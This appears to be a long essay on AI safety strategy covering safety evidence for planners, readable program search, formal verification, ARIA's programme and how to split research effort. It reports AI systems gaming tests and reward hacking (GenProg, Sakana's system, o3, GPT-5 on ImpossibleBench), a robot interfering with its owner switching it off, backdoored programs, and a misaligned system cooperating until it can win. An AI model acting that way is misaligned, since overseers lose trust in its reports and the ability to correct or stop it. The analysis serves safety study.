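Before giving such a planner more computing power, more freedom or more machines, a developer should be able to show the following. A funder can ask for the same evidence before paying for the next stage.

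1. The complete cost function, including the lowest weight that the configurator can give each guardrail. If part of the cost is a learned score, the developer should publish what the raters saw and what they were asked to judge.

2. The true quality of the plans at the top of the list. Testers should examine the 1,000 highest-scoring plans, not 1,000 random ones, using a measure that played no part in training. They should then let the planner search ten times longer. If the predicted score rises while the true quality falls, the planner has started to exploit errors, and more computing power will make it worse.

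3. Enough trials to support the claimed accident rate. If a robot makes 3,000 movements without breaking a guardrail, the developer can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000. At 225 movements an hour, that still allows an accident every four and a half hours. Showing a rate below one in a million takes about 3 million clean movements, or nearly six days of continuous work by 100 robots. Simulated trials are cheaper, but if the simulator is the system's own world model, it will miss the same accidents that the planner does. A mathematical proof would have the same weakness.

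4. Tests in which obedience is expensive. The robot's battery should be low, its task nearly finished and its owner about to switch it off. If it interferes in 2 trials out of 500 when little is at stake and 40 out of 500 when a lot is, the guardrail is only one more cost for the planner to outweigh.

5. The same results after the world model has learned more. Testers can keep 1,000 recorded scenes whose correct scores they know and run them after every update. If scenes of injured people begin to score better, the fixed cost function has lost track of what it was meant to measure.

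6. Some ability to read the critic. Byrnes notes that if developers could see which features of a plan make it attractive to the system, they could compare these directly with what they intended, without relying on a perfect score. LeCun's design helps because the critic is a separate component in a known place, whereas an LLM has no part with that label. One commenter warned that the critic and the actor might each develop planning abilities of their own, so developers should probe both. They could begin by planting a known flaw in the critic, such as a preference for red rooms, and checking whether a team that hasn't been told about it can find it.

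## Aligning systems that write or search for programs

A neural network's critic is hard to read even when engineers know where it is. Programs are easier to read because people designed programming languages to be readable, and supporters of symbolic AI think this makes it safer. Case and Danger describe the reasoning of AlexNot, their puzzle solver without neural networks, as "100% human-readable" and argue that more symbolic AI would be good for security. They are right about short programs, but their claim is much weaker for programs long enough to run a company or a robot.

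### A program someone can check

In this invented puzzle, each grid is a single row and 0 is an empty cell.

| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 3 0 0 3 | 3 3 3 3 |
| Example 2 | 0 5 0 0 | 0 5 0 0 |
| Example 3 | 2 0 2 0 | 2 2 2 0 |
| Test | 0 4 0 4 | ? |

A three-line program solves it:

1. Find the coloured cells in the row.
2. If there are exactly two and their colours match, paint every cell between them that colour.
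3. Return the row.

For the test row, the program returns 0 4 4 4. Only line 2 changes anything, and it paints only with a colour already in the row. So the program will never add a new colour to any row, which no number of examples could establish.

Line 2 also makes the program leave a row unchanged if it has three coloured cells, a case the examples don't cover. A reader can judge whether that is right before such a row comes up, whereas people usually discover such a rule in a neural network by trying new inputs.

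### How AlexNot finds its programs

AlexNot looks for the program that best compresses a puzzle, meaning the one that lets it describe the examples in the fewest bits. In simplified form, it tries to minimize

total length = length of the program + length of the corrections

Suppose program A takes 40 bits and reproduces every example. Program B takes only 25 bits but gets two cells wrong, and each correction adds 10 bits. B's total is 45, so A is the better choice even though it is longer. A program that listed all the outputs would make no mistakes, but it would usually be much too long.

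AlexNot finds good programs by evolutionary search. Pattern-matchers, which are also ordinary code, guide the search by looking for things nearly everyone understands, such as movement, counting and sameness.

The result is a range of programs with approximate probabilities. In the standard mathematics, each extra bit halves a program's probability, so A, which is five bits shorter than B, would be 2^5 = 32 times as probable. These probabilities could be useful for safety, because a robot could stop and ask someone if the most probable programs gave different next actions.

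AlexNot solved 16 of the 120 public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles (13.33%), using 30 seconds of processor time on each. Case and Danger call this score comparable to the top three in the 2025 contest, which ARC Prize lists as 24.0%, 16.5% and 12.6%. AlexNot's score was close to third place, and it was more than 5,000 times cheaper per puzzle, but the contestants faced hidden puzzles.

A second version, AlexNot-ODE, rediscovers equations in physics, the life sciences and business from a few noisy measurements. This may matter more for safety than the puzzles do, because engineers can check an equation that predicts how a machine will move.

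Readable systems are still much less capable. The 2026 contest winner solved more than nine in ten puzzles, while AlexNot solved fewer than one in seven. Case and Danger hope the low cost of running AlexNot will help prevent a few companies from controlling AI, but a dangerous system that was this cheap to run would also be available to anyone.

### The guide behind the program

Most of the stronger program searches rely on a neural network to suggest candidates. In *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again*, Berman describes a search in which the LLM Grok-4 writes 30 possible rules for a puzzle in plain English. If none works perfectly, it revises the best five separately, then combines the best five into five new ones. Anyone can read all 40 rules, but not Grok-4's reasons for suggesting them. English is also less exact than code, so two readers could apply the same rule differently.

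The hidden reasons wouldn't matter if people could check the finished program completely. They could trust a fully checked sorting program even if an untrustworthy network wrote it. The guide is dangerous when the checking is incomplete. Suppose 20 programs would pass every test, and one has a back door that lets an outsider take control. Choosing at random would select that program 5% of the time. A guide that favoured it, for whatever reason, might select it every time, and the test results would look the same.

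One defence is to limit what any program can do. *Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* (Joffe and Eliasmith, 2026) presents a solver that writes programs about the objects in a grid, in a small language made for the purpose. If a language has no instruction for connecting to the internet, the guide can't use it to write a back door that does so. But the same limit would stop the system from sending an email, so this defence suits puzzles better than office work.

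### Programs too long to read

The component of Claude Code that Gary Marcus celebrated has 486 branch points and 12 levels of nesting. If every branch were an independent yes-or-no choice, there would be about 10^146 routes through the code. Most can't occur, but a reader has to work out which ones can. Marcus calls the symbolic part "a mess" and says AI also needs major advances in software engineering. At 200 lines an hour, reading all 500,000 lines of Claude Code would take 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work, and Anthropic would have changed much of the code by then.

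A program can also look short because it relies on a large library. Suppose a system builds its own library, and every function in it makes three calls to functions one level down. With five levels, a three-line program stands for 3^5 = 243 basic operations, and anyone who wants to understand it has to work out what functions with names like "function 37" do.

Developers can plant flaws in programs to test when reviewers can no longer reliably find them by reading the code. If reviewers find 19 of 20 planted back doors in 50-line programs but only 6 of 20 in 5,000-line programs, developers should not rely on reading to check the longer ones.

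### Passing the test without doing the job

Even a short, readable program can do the wrong thing, because the search accepts anything that passes its test. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects some early cases. GenProg, which repairs software by evolutionary search, had to fix a faulty sorting program. The test checked only whether the output was in order, so GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which has nothing out of order. Another test compared a program's output with a file of correct answers. GenProg's solution deleted the file and output nothing, and the test counted that as a match.

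LLMs that write programs have done similar things:

- In February 2025 the company Sakana AI announced a system that evolved faster code for graphics chips. Sakana soon admitted that the system had exploited a flaw in the evaluation software to avoid some of the checks for correctness.
- In June 2025 METR reported that OpenAI's o3, which was supposed to make a program faster, had written code that found the answer the scoring software had already computed and returned that. It also interfered with the timing.
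- For *ImpossibleBench* (2025), Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini altered programming tests so that they contradicted the written instructions. A model could pass only by ignoring the instructions, and GPT-5 passed 76% of the time on one set.

Readable code makes such cheating easier to catch. Anyone who reads a program that only returns an empty list can tell that it doesn't sort. But someone has to read the code, and a search can produce thousands of programs a day. Hidden tests help, as they do against reward hacking, but developers must also store the answers and scoring software where the program can't reach them. If programs pass 95% of the visible tests but only 60% of the hidden ones, the search is fitting the visible tests instead of solving the task.

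### Proving that a list comes out sorted

Ten different numbers can appear in 3.6 million orders, and twenty in more than 2 × 10^18, so nobody can test a sorting program on every list. Formal verification replaces the tests with a mathematical proof. It begins with a specification, an exact statement of what the program must do:

1. No item in the output is larger than the one after it.
2. The output contains the same items as the input, each the same number of times.

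One simple method starts with an empty list and inserts the items one at a time, each just before the first item larger than it. The empty list is in order. If the list is in order before an insertion, everything to the left of the new item is no larger than it and everything to the right is larger, so the list stays in order. Each insertion adds one item and removes none, so the final list has exactly the items of the input. This proves both conditions for every finite list.

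If the programmer forgets the second condition, however, someone could validly prove that GenProg's empty list is correct. A proof rules out any departure from the specification, but it can't show that the specification itself is right. The programmer can look for mistakes in the specification by writing ten deliberately bad programs, such as one that returns nothing and one that drops duplicates, and checking whether it rejects them all.

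### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, extends this idea to AI systems that act in the world. The plan has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that, if the world model is right, the system will meet the specification, or at least that the probability of a violation is no higher than a stated bound.

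In one example, the specification for a delivery robot is that it must have stopped before any contact with a person. The world model assumes that the robot travels at 1.5 metres a second, takes 0.2 seconds to react, and then slows by at least 3 metres a second every second. It also assumes that people approach at no more than 2 metres a second.

The robot takes 0.2 seconds to react and 1.5/3 = 0.5 seconds to brake. It travels 0.3 metres while reacting and 0.375 metres while braking, and a person can cover 1.4 metres in those 0.7 seconds, so the gap between them can shrink by up to 2.075 metres. If the robot brakes whenever someone is within 2.1 metres, the specification holds. The proof doesn't depend on what the person is thinking or on how the robot chooses its route. A simple program can enforce the rule on an LLM, a JEPA planner or a brain-like system, so this kind of work could remain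 useful after a change of paradigm.

But a running child may approach at 5 metres a second, and then the robot needs nearly 4.2 metres. The proof is correct for its world model, which left out running children.

"No one is harmed" is much harder to specify than "the robot has stopped". A stationary robot can block a fire exit or hold up an ambulance. A limit on force would prevent the robot from pushing someone out of the path of a car. The designers must also decide whether distress counts as harm, how many years ahead to look, and whether the robot is responsible if the person would have been hurt anyway. Even if they answer all these questions, the verifier still needs a world model that covers medicine, traffic and human behaviour.

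### What critics say, and the replies

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) focuses on the world model. He argues that a proof about the physical world is only as good as the description and measurements behind it, and that nobody can obtain these in enough detail for the threats people worry about most.

Supporters reply that the model can be rough if it errs on the safe side. The robot needs only an upper limit on how fast people move, and a designer who wants to include running children can raise the limit to 5 metres a second. This argument is convincing for collisions but much less so for an AI that gives medical advice or designs proteins, because a limit wide enough to cover everything that might happen could rule out every useful action.

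Another objection is that proving programs correct takes too much work. In 2009, researchers finished proving the correctness of seL4, the core of an operating system. It had about 8,700 lines of code, and the proof took about 20 person-years. At that rate, a proof for Claude Code's harness would take more than 1,100 person-years. Supporters expect AI to write the proofs, and the AI wouldn't have to be trustworthy because a small program can check every step. People would still have to write and check the specification, and a large system's specification could become too long to read.

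A proof about one company's AI also doesn't restrain its competitors. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* therefore proposes that developers be required to show that any system above certain levels of risk or ability is safe, to a standard at least as strict as those for other safety-critical systems. The paper argues that systems with safety guarantees could remain competitive, but nobody has yet produced such a guarantee for a general-purpose AI.

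### The British programme in 2026

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set aside £59 million to try the idea, with Dalrymple in charge. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* says that existing techniques can't be relied on to keep advanced AI safe, and that very little research had gone into numerical guarantees. ARIA planned a common language and platform in which people could write world models and specifications and check proofs. It also funded six teams to study how specifications could reflect a society's values, which addresses part of the difficulty with "no one is harmed".

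A single new organization was to do the machine learning, with a budget of £18 million according to DevelopmentAid's *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025). ARIA (2025) explained in November why it had cancelled this part of the programme shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple thought it more likely than not that no applicant would succeed. Based on the last four or five frontier models, he also expected ordinary frontier models to acquire many of the necessary abilities soon.

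In 2026 Nora Ammann took over as director, and ARIA announced a shift toward applications, probably starting with cybersecurity and microelectronics. It is now spending £22 million on eight projects that test whether AI can help prove real software and hardware correct. According to ARIA, the projects range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices. The programme also reviews new proposals every quarter, though ARIA expects to fund only a few.

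These projects are more likely to succeed because their goals are closer to sorting a list than to preventing all harm. They could also be useful whichever AI design prevails. LeCun blamed the Hugging Face break-in on badly designed sandboxes. A sandbox is software, so engineers can specify much of what it must prevent. A proof that it meets the specification would not cover attacks the specification left out, such as persuading an employee to grant access.

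### Marcus and Chollet on the danger

Marcus has long wanted governments to require evidence of safety. In May 2023 he told a US Senate subcommittee that AI needed a safety review before wide release, similar to the review for new drugs. In *Govern or be governed*, Zuckerman (2025) reports a talk in which Marcus compared AI with aircraft to answer companies that oppose regulation for the sake of innovation. Marcus also said that LLMs are terrible in new situations with little information, and that society had organized itself around a single experimental technology. On that view, a system can be dangerous because it is unreliable, even if it is far from superintelligent.

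Marcus grew more worried in 2026 as the systems improved. On 3 September, the day GPT-6 Astra came out, he wrote that without knowing more about how it worked, he felt less confident about what new risks it might bring. "I doubt the world is ready," he added. On 29 September, while technology executives were meeting President Trump, he told PBS News that self-regulation was not enough. On 5 October, Fox Business' *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths* (2026) reported that he had again called for more regulation. LeCun said that month that he was unconcerned.

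But Marcus doesn't think every AI law would be adequate. Fortune's *Gary Marcus* page lists a May 2026 commentary he wrote with Jeffrey Sonnenfeld and Stephen Henriques. According to its headline, Americans have proposed 1,200 AI bills but have no good way to test any of them.

In his best-known writing on risk, *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017), Chollet argued that intelligence depends on a body, an environment and a culture, so an AI couldn't make itself vastly more intelligent just by improving its own code. He pointed out that science also improves its own tools, yet advances at a roughly steady pace because each discovery is harder than the last. This is an argument against a sudden takeoff, but an AI could still do harm without improving itself.

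In *What worries me about AI* (2018), Chollet was more concerned that companies and governments would use AI to manipulate people through their news feeds. He wanted users to be able to set the goals of the algorithms that choose what they see. This would require users to say exactly what they want from an algorithm, which the people who tested GenProg's sorting program failed to do. Both essays came before ChatGPT, so they are weak evidence of what he thinks now.

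## Dividing research effort between language models and a possible successor

After seeing the evidence from 2026, the funder gives LLMs a 33% chance of becoming AGI and a new paradigm about 60%, with the remainder for nobody building AGI. To decide how to spend ten salaries, she also needs to judge whether work on an unfinished design is worth doing yet and find out how many people are already doing it.

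### Jet engines in 1930

Yann LeCun thinks such work is premature. In June 2023 he compared it to asking someone in 1930, before anyone had invented a turbojet, "how are you going to make a turbo-jet safe?" (NDTV, *Meta Scientist Yann LeCun Dismisses AI Threat To Humanity*). He also said that turbojets sound frightening, but careful engineering made them one of the most reliable technologies in existence (Kahn 2023, *Meta’s chief A.I. scientist calls A.I. doomers ‘preposterous’*). A written version of the comparison, quoted in the forum post *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI safety*, gives the year as 1920.

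The choice of year matters because Frank Whittle applied for a patent on a turbojet in January 1930. His engine first ran in 1937, and jet airliners began carrying passengers in 1952. In an interview for TIME's *Yann LeCun*, LeCun said that nobody had begun to solve the safety problem because nobody had a good design for a superintelligent system. But *The entire industry is digging the same trench* (Knees and Holtermann, 2026) reports that his 2022 design now has €890 million in funding. By his own comparison, the design is at about the stage of Whittle's patent.

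Some jet safety research was done before there were jets. Engineers had been studying metal fatigue since the nineteenth century, when railway axles kept breaking. Metal fatigue also destroyed two Comets, the first jet airliners, which broke up in the air in early 1954 because repeated pressurization had cracked their cabins. The earlier research hadn't prevented these crashes, so somebody also has to apply the general work to the particular machine. LeCun told TIME that airliners took decades of fine-tuning to become safe, and the editors added a note that the trial and error had killed thousands of passengers.

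### Other reasons to wait

The philosopher Toby Ord gives a more careful argument for delay in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). The further off a danger is, the harder it is to see what would help, a problem Ord calls nearsightedness. Early work may address the wrong danger or the wrong part of it. Other people might also have done the work anyway, or done it more easily with later tools. Ord thought specific research done then could plausibly be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later. But he assumed that most of the risk from AI lay 25 to 35 years away, and the penalty for working early should be smaller for a design that could arrive in five.

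Daniel Filan, one of 17 AI safety experts interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety*, recalled that many people once expected the first general AI to resemble AlphaGo, the Go program. Someone who prepared for such a system in 2016 would have been surprised by ChatGPT. The effort wouldn't have been a complete waste, since developers now train LLMs with a lot of reinforcement learning, which AlphaGo also used.

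Two of the other experts would concentrate on LLMs however likely a different design is, because researchers can study LLMs now. They compared this to a person watching out for an oncoming truck before worrying about heart disease, even though heart disease may be more likely to kill them. That makes sense for one person, but a research field can divide its effort between both problems, and researchers can already study small versions of some of the alternatives.

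### Reasons to start now

Some research has to happen in stages. Suppose a safe cost function needs four stages of three years each, and hiring more people doesn't shorten any of them. A team that starts in January 2027 would finish at the end of 2038, and two years' warning wouldn't cover even the first stage. Ord was less certain of this argument than of his others because examples from business suggested a lead time of only a couple of years.

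Steven Byrnes gives reasons to expect alignment work for a new paradigm to need more time. The straightforward approaches need a learned score whose errors a planner can't exploit, and machine learning researchers have long failed to solve that kind of problem. Another approach might need a wiring diagram of a human brain, which he thinks is decades away. He also doubts that small accidents will give people time to react, because a capable system with bad aims has reason to cooperate until it can win.

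Work on a distant danger may need to start early if the research will take a long time. *Reply to LeCun on AI safety* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes a half-joking Facebook post in which LeCun put any risk of an AI takeover at least "another few decades" away. Ten of those years have passed. If "few" means three, the risk could arise as early as 2046, and research that takes twenty years would need to start by 2026.

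Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, adds that today's researchers matter most if AI comes early, because fewer people will have had time to help. He compared work aimed at AI within 20 years with work aimed at AI 20 to 70 years away. The relative value of the early work is

(relative chance of early AI) × (relative usefulness of work done now) × (total work on the late case / total work on the early case)

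Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute supplied guesses with medians of 0.22, 1.5 and 10. The product of these medians is 3.3, so an extra year of work on the early case was about three times as valuable as one on the late case, even though the early case was much less likely. Multiplying the lowest guesses gives 0.12 and multiplying the highest gives 153, so the median result deserves little trust. In a second model, work attracts more work and the late case benefits for longer, so late work is instead about 1.5 times as valuable as early work.

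The funder can still use the first model to choose among successors. Suppose that 50 people now work on the safety of non-LLM designs. If such a design succeeds in five years, they will have done 250 researcher-years of work by then. If it takes 25 years and the group grows, the total might be 5,000. One extra researcher-year is then 20 times as large a share of the total in the early case as in the late one. Even if the late case is five times as likely, the extra year does four times as much expected good in the early case. She should therefore fund safety work on designs that people are already building and leave still-unknown designs to later researchers.

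### How the field divides its effort now

Byrnes believes very few people are preparing for anything but LLMs. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he guesses that more than 95% of people in AI alignment, safety and governance think LLMs are on a smooth path to superintelligence.

The interviews suggest a more divided field. Of the 11 experts with a clear view, seven expected the first human-level AI to be roughly an LLM with improvements, and four (36%) expected something quite different. This isn't a reliable estimate either, because the interviewer chose people partly for their diversity of opinion and finished in February 2024. The two estimates may also measure different things. Byrnes complains that many colleagues agree that a big change of design is possible but answer every other question as if it weren't.

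The funder Coefficient Giving has put more than $205 million into work on transformative AI since January 2024, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, but that total doesn't separate LLM work from the rest. The article also says that research is concentrated in a few small clusters rather than spread widely, which makes Byrnes's general complaint more believable.

The funder could get a better estimate in a week by sorting 200 recent grants into work that needs an LLM, work that would suit any design, and work meant for another design. If 10 of the 200 are in the last group, that group's share of all recent grants is probably between 3% and 9%.

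### A model of the best division

Nobody knows how hard either safety problem is. Cotton-Barratt argues that in such cases each doubling of effort adds about the same chance of success, so returns are logarithmic. Take a forecaster who gives LLMs a 70% chance of becoming AGI and a new paradigm 30%. If s is the share of the whole field's effort that goes to the successor, and neither kind of work helps with the other, she wants the largest value of

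0.7 × ln(1 − s) + 0.3 × ln(s)

At the best division, moving one more person in either direction gains nothing, so 0.7 / (1 − s) = 0.3 / s. This gives s = 30%, so the best share equals the probability.

Small mistakes in the split do little harm in this model. A share of 20% does as much harm as losing 3% of all the researchers, and a share of 5% as much as losing 28%.

The best share for the successor is smaller if much of the work on it could wait. Suppose there is a 50% chance that work done now will fit the eventual design, and a 60% chance that later researchers wouldn't have time to do it. The work then counts for 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 of its full value. The weight on the successor falls from 0.3 to 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, and the best share falls to 0.09 / (0.7 + 0.09), or about 11%. Under these assumptions, a share of 5% does only as much harm as losing 3% of the researchers, so the field's present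 division might be nearly right.

The 0.3 has to be the chance that the whole effort matters. If each hour of early work instead achieves only 0.3 times as much, the best share stays at 30%, because doubling slow work adds as much chance of success as doubling fast work.

Transfer changes the answer even more. The table shows the best share of effort for successor-specific work when each hour of LLM work also counts as a fraction of an hour of successor work. It covers the forecaster and the funder, with and without the 0.3 discount.

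| Transfer from LLM work | Forecaster, full value | Forecaster, discounted | Funder, full value | Funder, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 11% | 65% | 35% |
| 10% | 22% | 2% | 61% | 28% |
| 20% | 13% | 0% | 56% | 19% |
| 30% | 0% | 0% | 49% | 8% |

A zero here means that LLM work already covers the successor as well as the forecaster would want. But transfer is never equal across all parts of the successor's safety problem. Probes may carry over to a JEPA planner, while almost nothing learned from LLMs helps with writing its cost function. If half of the problem gets 30% transfer and the other half gets none, the forecaster's best share at full value is 15%, all of it for the half with no transfer.

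These shares are for the whole field, and the funder controls only ten salaries. Suppose the field has 1,000 researchers, of whom 50 work on successors, and transfer is 10%. With the discount, one more person on successors is worth 2.6 times as much as one more on LLMs to the funder, but only 0.8 times as much to the forecaster. A year spent on a shared method that counts as 60% of a year's work on each problem is worth 2.0 times as much as a year of LLM work to the funder and about the same to the forecaster. Shared methods therefore suit someone who can't decide which of the two to believe, because they lose little compared with the best option under either view.

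The inputs and the logarithmic returns are all guesses, but some are easier to improve than others. Researchers can measure transfer with experiments and the current division of effort by counting grants. The discount is the hardest to check because it depends on what later researchers would have done.

### Ten salaries

Here is one way the funder might divide her money.

| Option | If LLMs become AGI | If another design does | Reason to stop | Salaries |
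|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methods likely to transfer, tested on LLMs and at least one other design | Useful | Probably useful | They fail on two other designs | 3 |
| Small experiments on JEPA planners and program searches | Slightly useful | Useful if the design resembles these | Results change with every small change to the system | 3 |
| Theory of cost functions and control | Slightly useful | Useful, but perhaps late | No experiment proposed after two years | 1 |
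| Training people | Useful if they can switch | Useful | Trainees all leave for ordinary LLM work | 2 |
| Agreements with developers of new designs | Of little use | Very useful if they hold | No developer signs within two years | 1 |

The small experiments are the best answer to LeCun's objection, because they let researchers test an existing machine instead of speculating about a future one. For example, a team could plant the same kind of flaw in the scores of a video planner and a program search, and measure how quickly each finds it. If the results are similar, the danger probably comes from searching rather than from the details of either design.

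The benefits of training researchers take time to appear. Suppose a mentor trains five people a year, one of whom goes into successor work. After five years, those recruits will have done 0 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 years of research, compared with 5 if the mentor had done research instead. The totals are equal after three years, so training is a poor choice for anyone who expects the new design within that time. Ord thought that training could be worth ten times as much as ordinary work, since trained people can move to whatever problem turns out to matter. Training programmes have no shortage of applicants. Transformer reports that applications to MATS, a programme for alignment researchers, grew about twentyfold in three years. But such programmes may lack mentors who work on anything other than LLMs.

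Only one salary goes to theory because theory is slow and easy to get wrong. Without that salary, nobody would work on the parts of the problem that LLM research does not help with.

Safety agreements are easiest to get before a system works. A developer could promise to let outsiders test its system at set intervals, and to warn a named regulator if the system's abilities jump. A small foundation has little to offer a company with €890 million, so the person in this job should approach the investors, customers and universities that the company needs. She could also ask for 1% of the company's money to go to safety. At €200,000 a year for each researcher, that €8.9 million would pay for 44 years of one researcher's work, nearly as much as the funder's ten salaries buy in five years.

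With the discount and 10% transfer, the forecaster's target for successor work is 2% of the field, which may be less than it already gets. She could keep the first row and the training and move the other five salaries to work on LLMs.

### When to shift effort

LeCun predicts that the industry will recognize the paradigm shift by early 2027, according to French Tech Journal's *Yann LeCun on What Comes After LLMs*. He has been too early before. Kahn reported that in 2023 LeCun expected companies to abandon LLMs almost completely within a few years. If no large AI company has put another design at the centre of a main product by the end of 2027, the funder should trust his dates less, but this would be much weaker evidence against his claim that LLMs are a dead end.

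She should move salaries towards successor work if:

- a system without an LLM learns a skilled job from little data or computing power;
- methods developed on LLMs keep failing on other designs, so that her estimate of transfer falls;
- experienced engineers leave the LLM companies for a rival design after seeing its results, which is better evidence than a funding round based on a promise.

She should move them towards LLMs if:

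- LLMs start learning on the job;
- a serious LLM accident shows that the danger is closer than she thought and that people with the right skills are scarce;
- companies that build other designs hire large safety teams and publish their work, so that her ten people would add little.

It helps to write down the size of each move in advance. She might review the plan every six months and move at most two salaries each time, since a researcher who changes subject may need a year to become useful. The first sign in the list above should be an exception, because if the warning period is only two years, it would allow only four reviews.

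### Mistakes to avoid

In this model, someone who is certain that LLMs will never become AGI has a reason to stop LLM work aimed at AGI and put all their effort into the successor. Some people treat skepticism about LLMs as a reason to do nothing, but that would be justified only if the successor were also a long way off and early work on it were nearly worthless.

It is also easy to count the same uncertainty twice. The forecaster already allowed for the possibility that LLMs get there first when she chose 30%. If she then halves the successor's weight because of that possibility, her discounted share falls from 11% to 6% for no reason. The same mistake can happen with the 0.3 discount, since part of it reflects the chance that later researchers will have enough time. Someone who has already cut the value of successor work because the new paradigm may be decades away shouldn't repeat that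 cut through the discount. A one-sentence note beside each number on which possibility it covers usually exposes the overlap.

A third mistake is to apply the field's best share to a single budget. If the field should spend 28% on successors but spends only 5%, the model implies that a funder who can pay ten salaries should spend all ten on successors, rather than 28% of her money. But if fifty funders act on the same argument at once, they can push the field's share past 28%, so she should ask the others what they plan to do.
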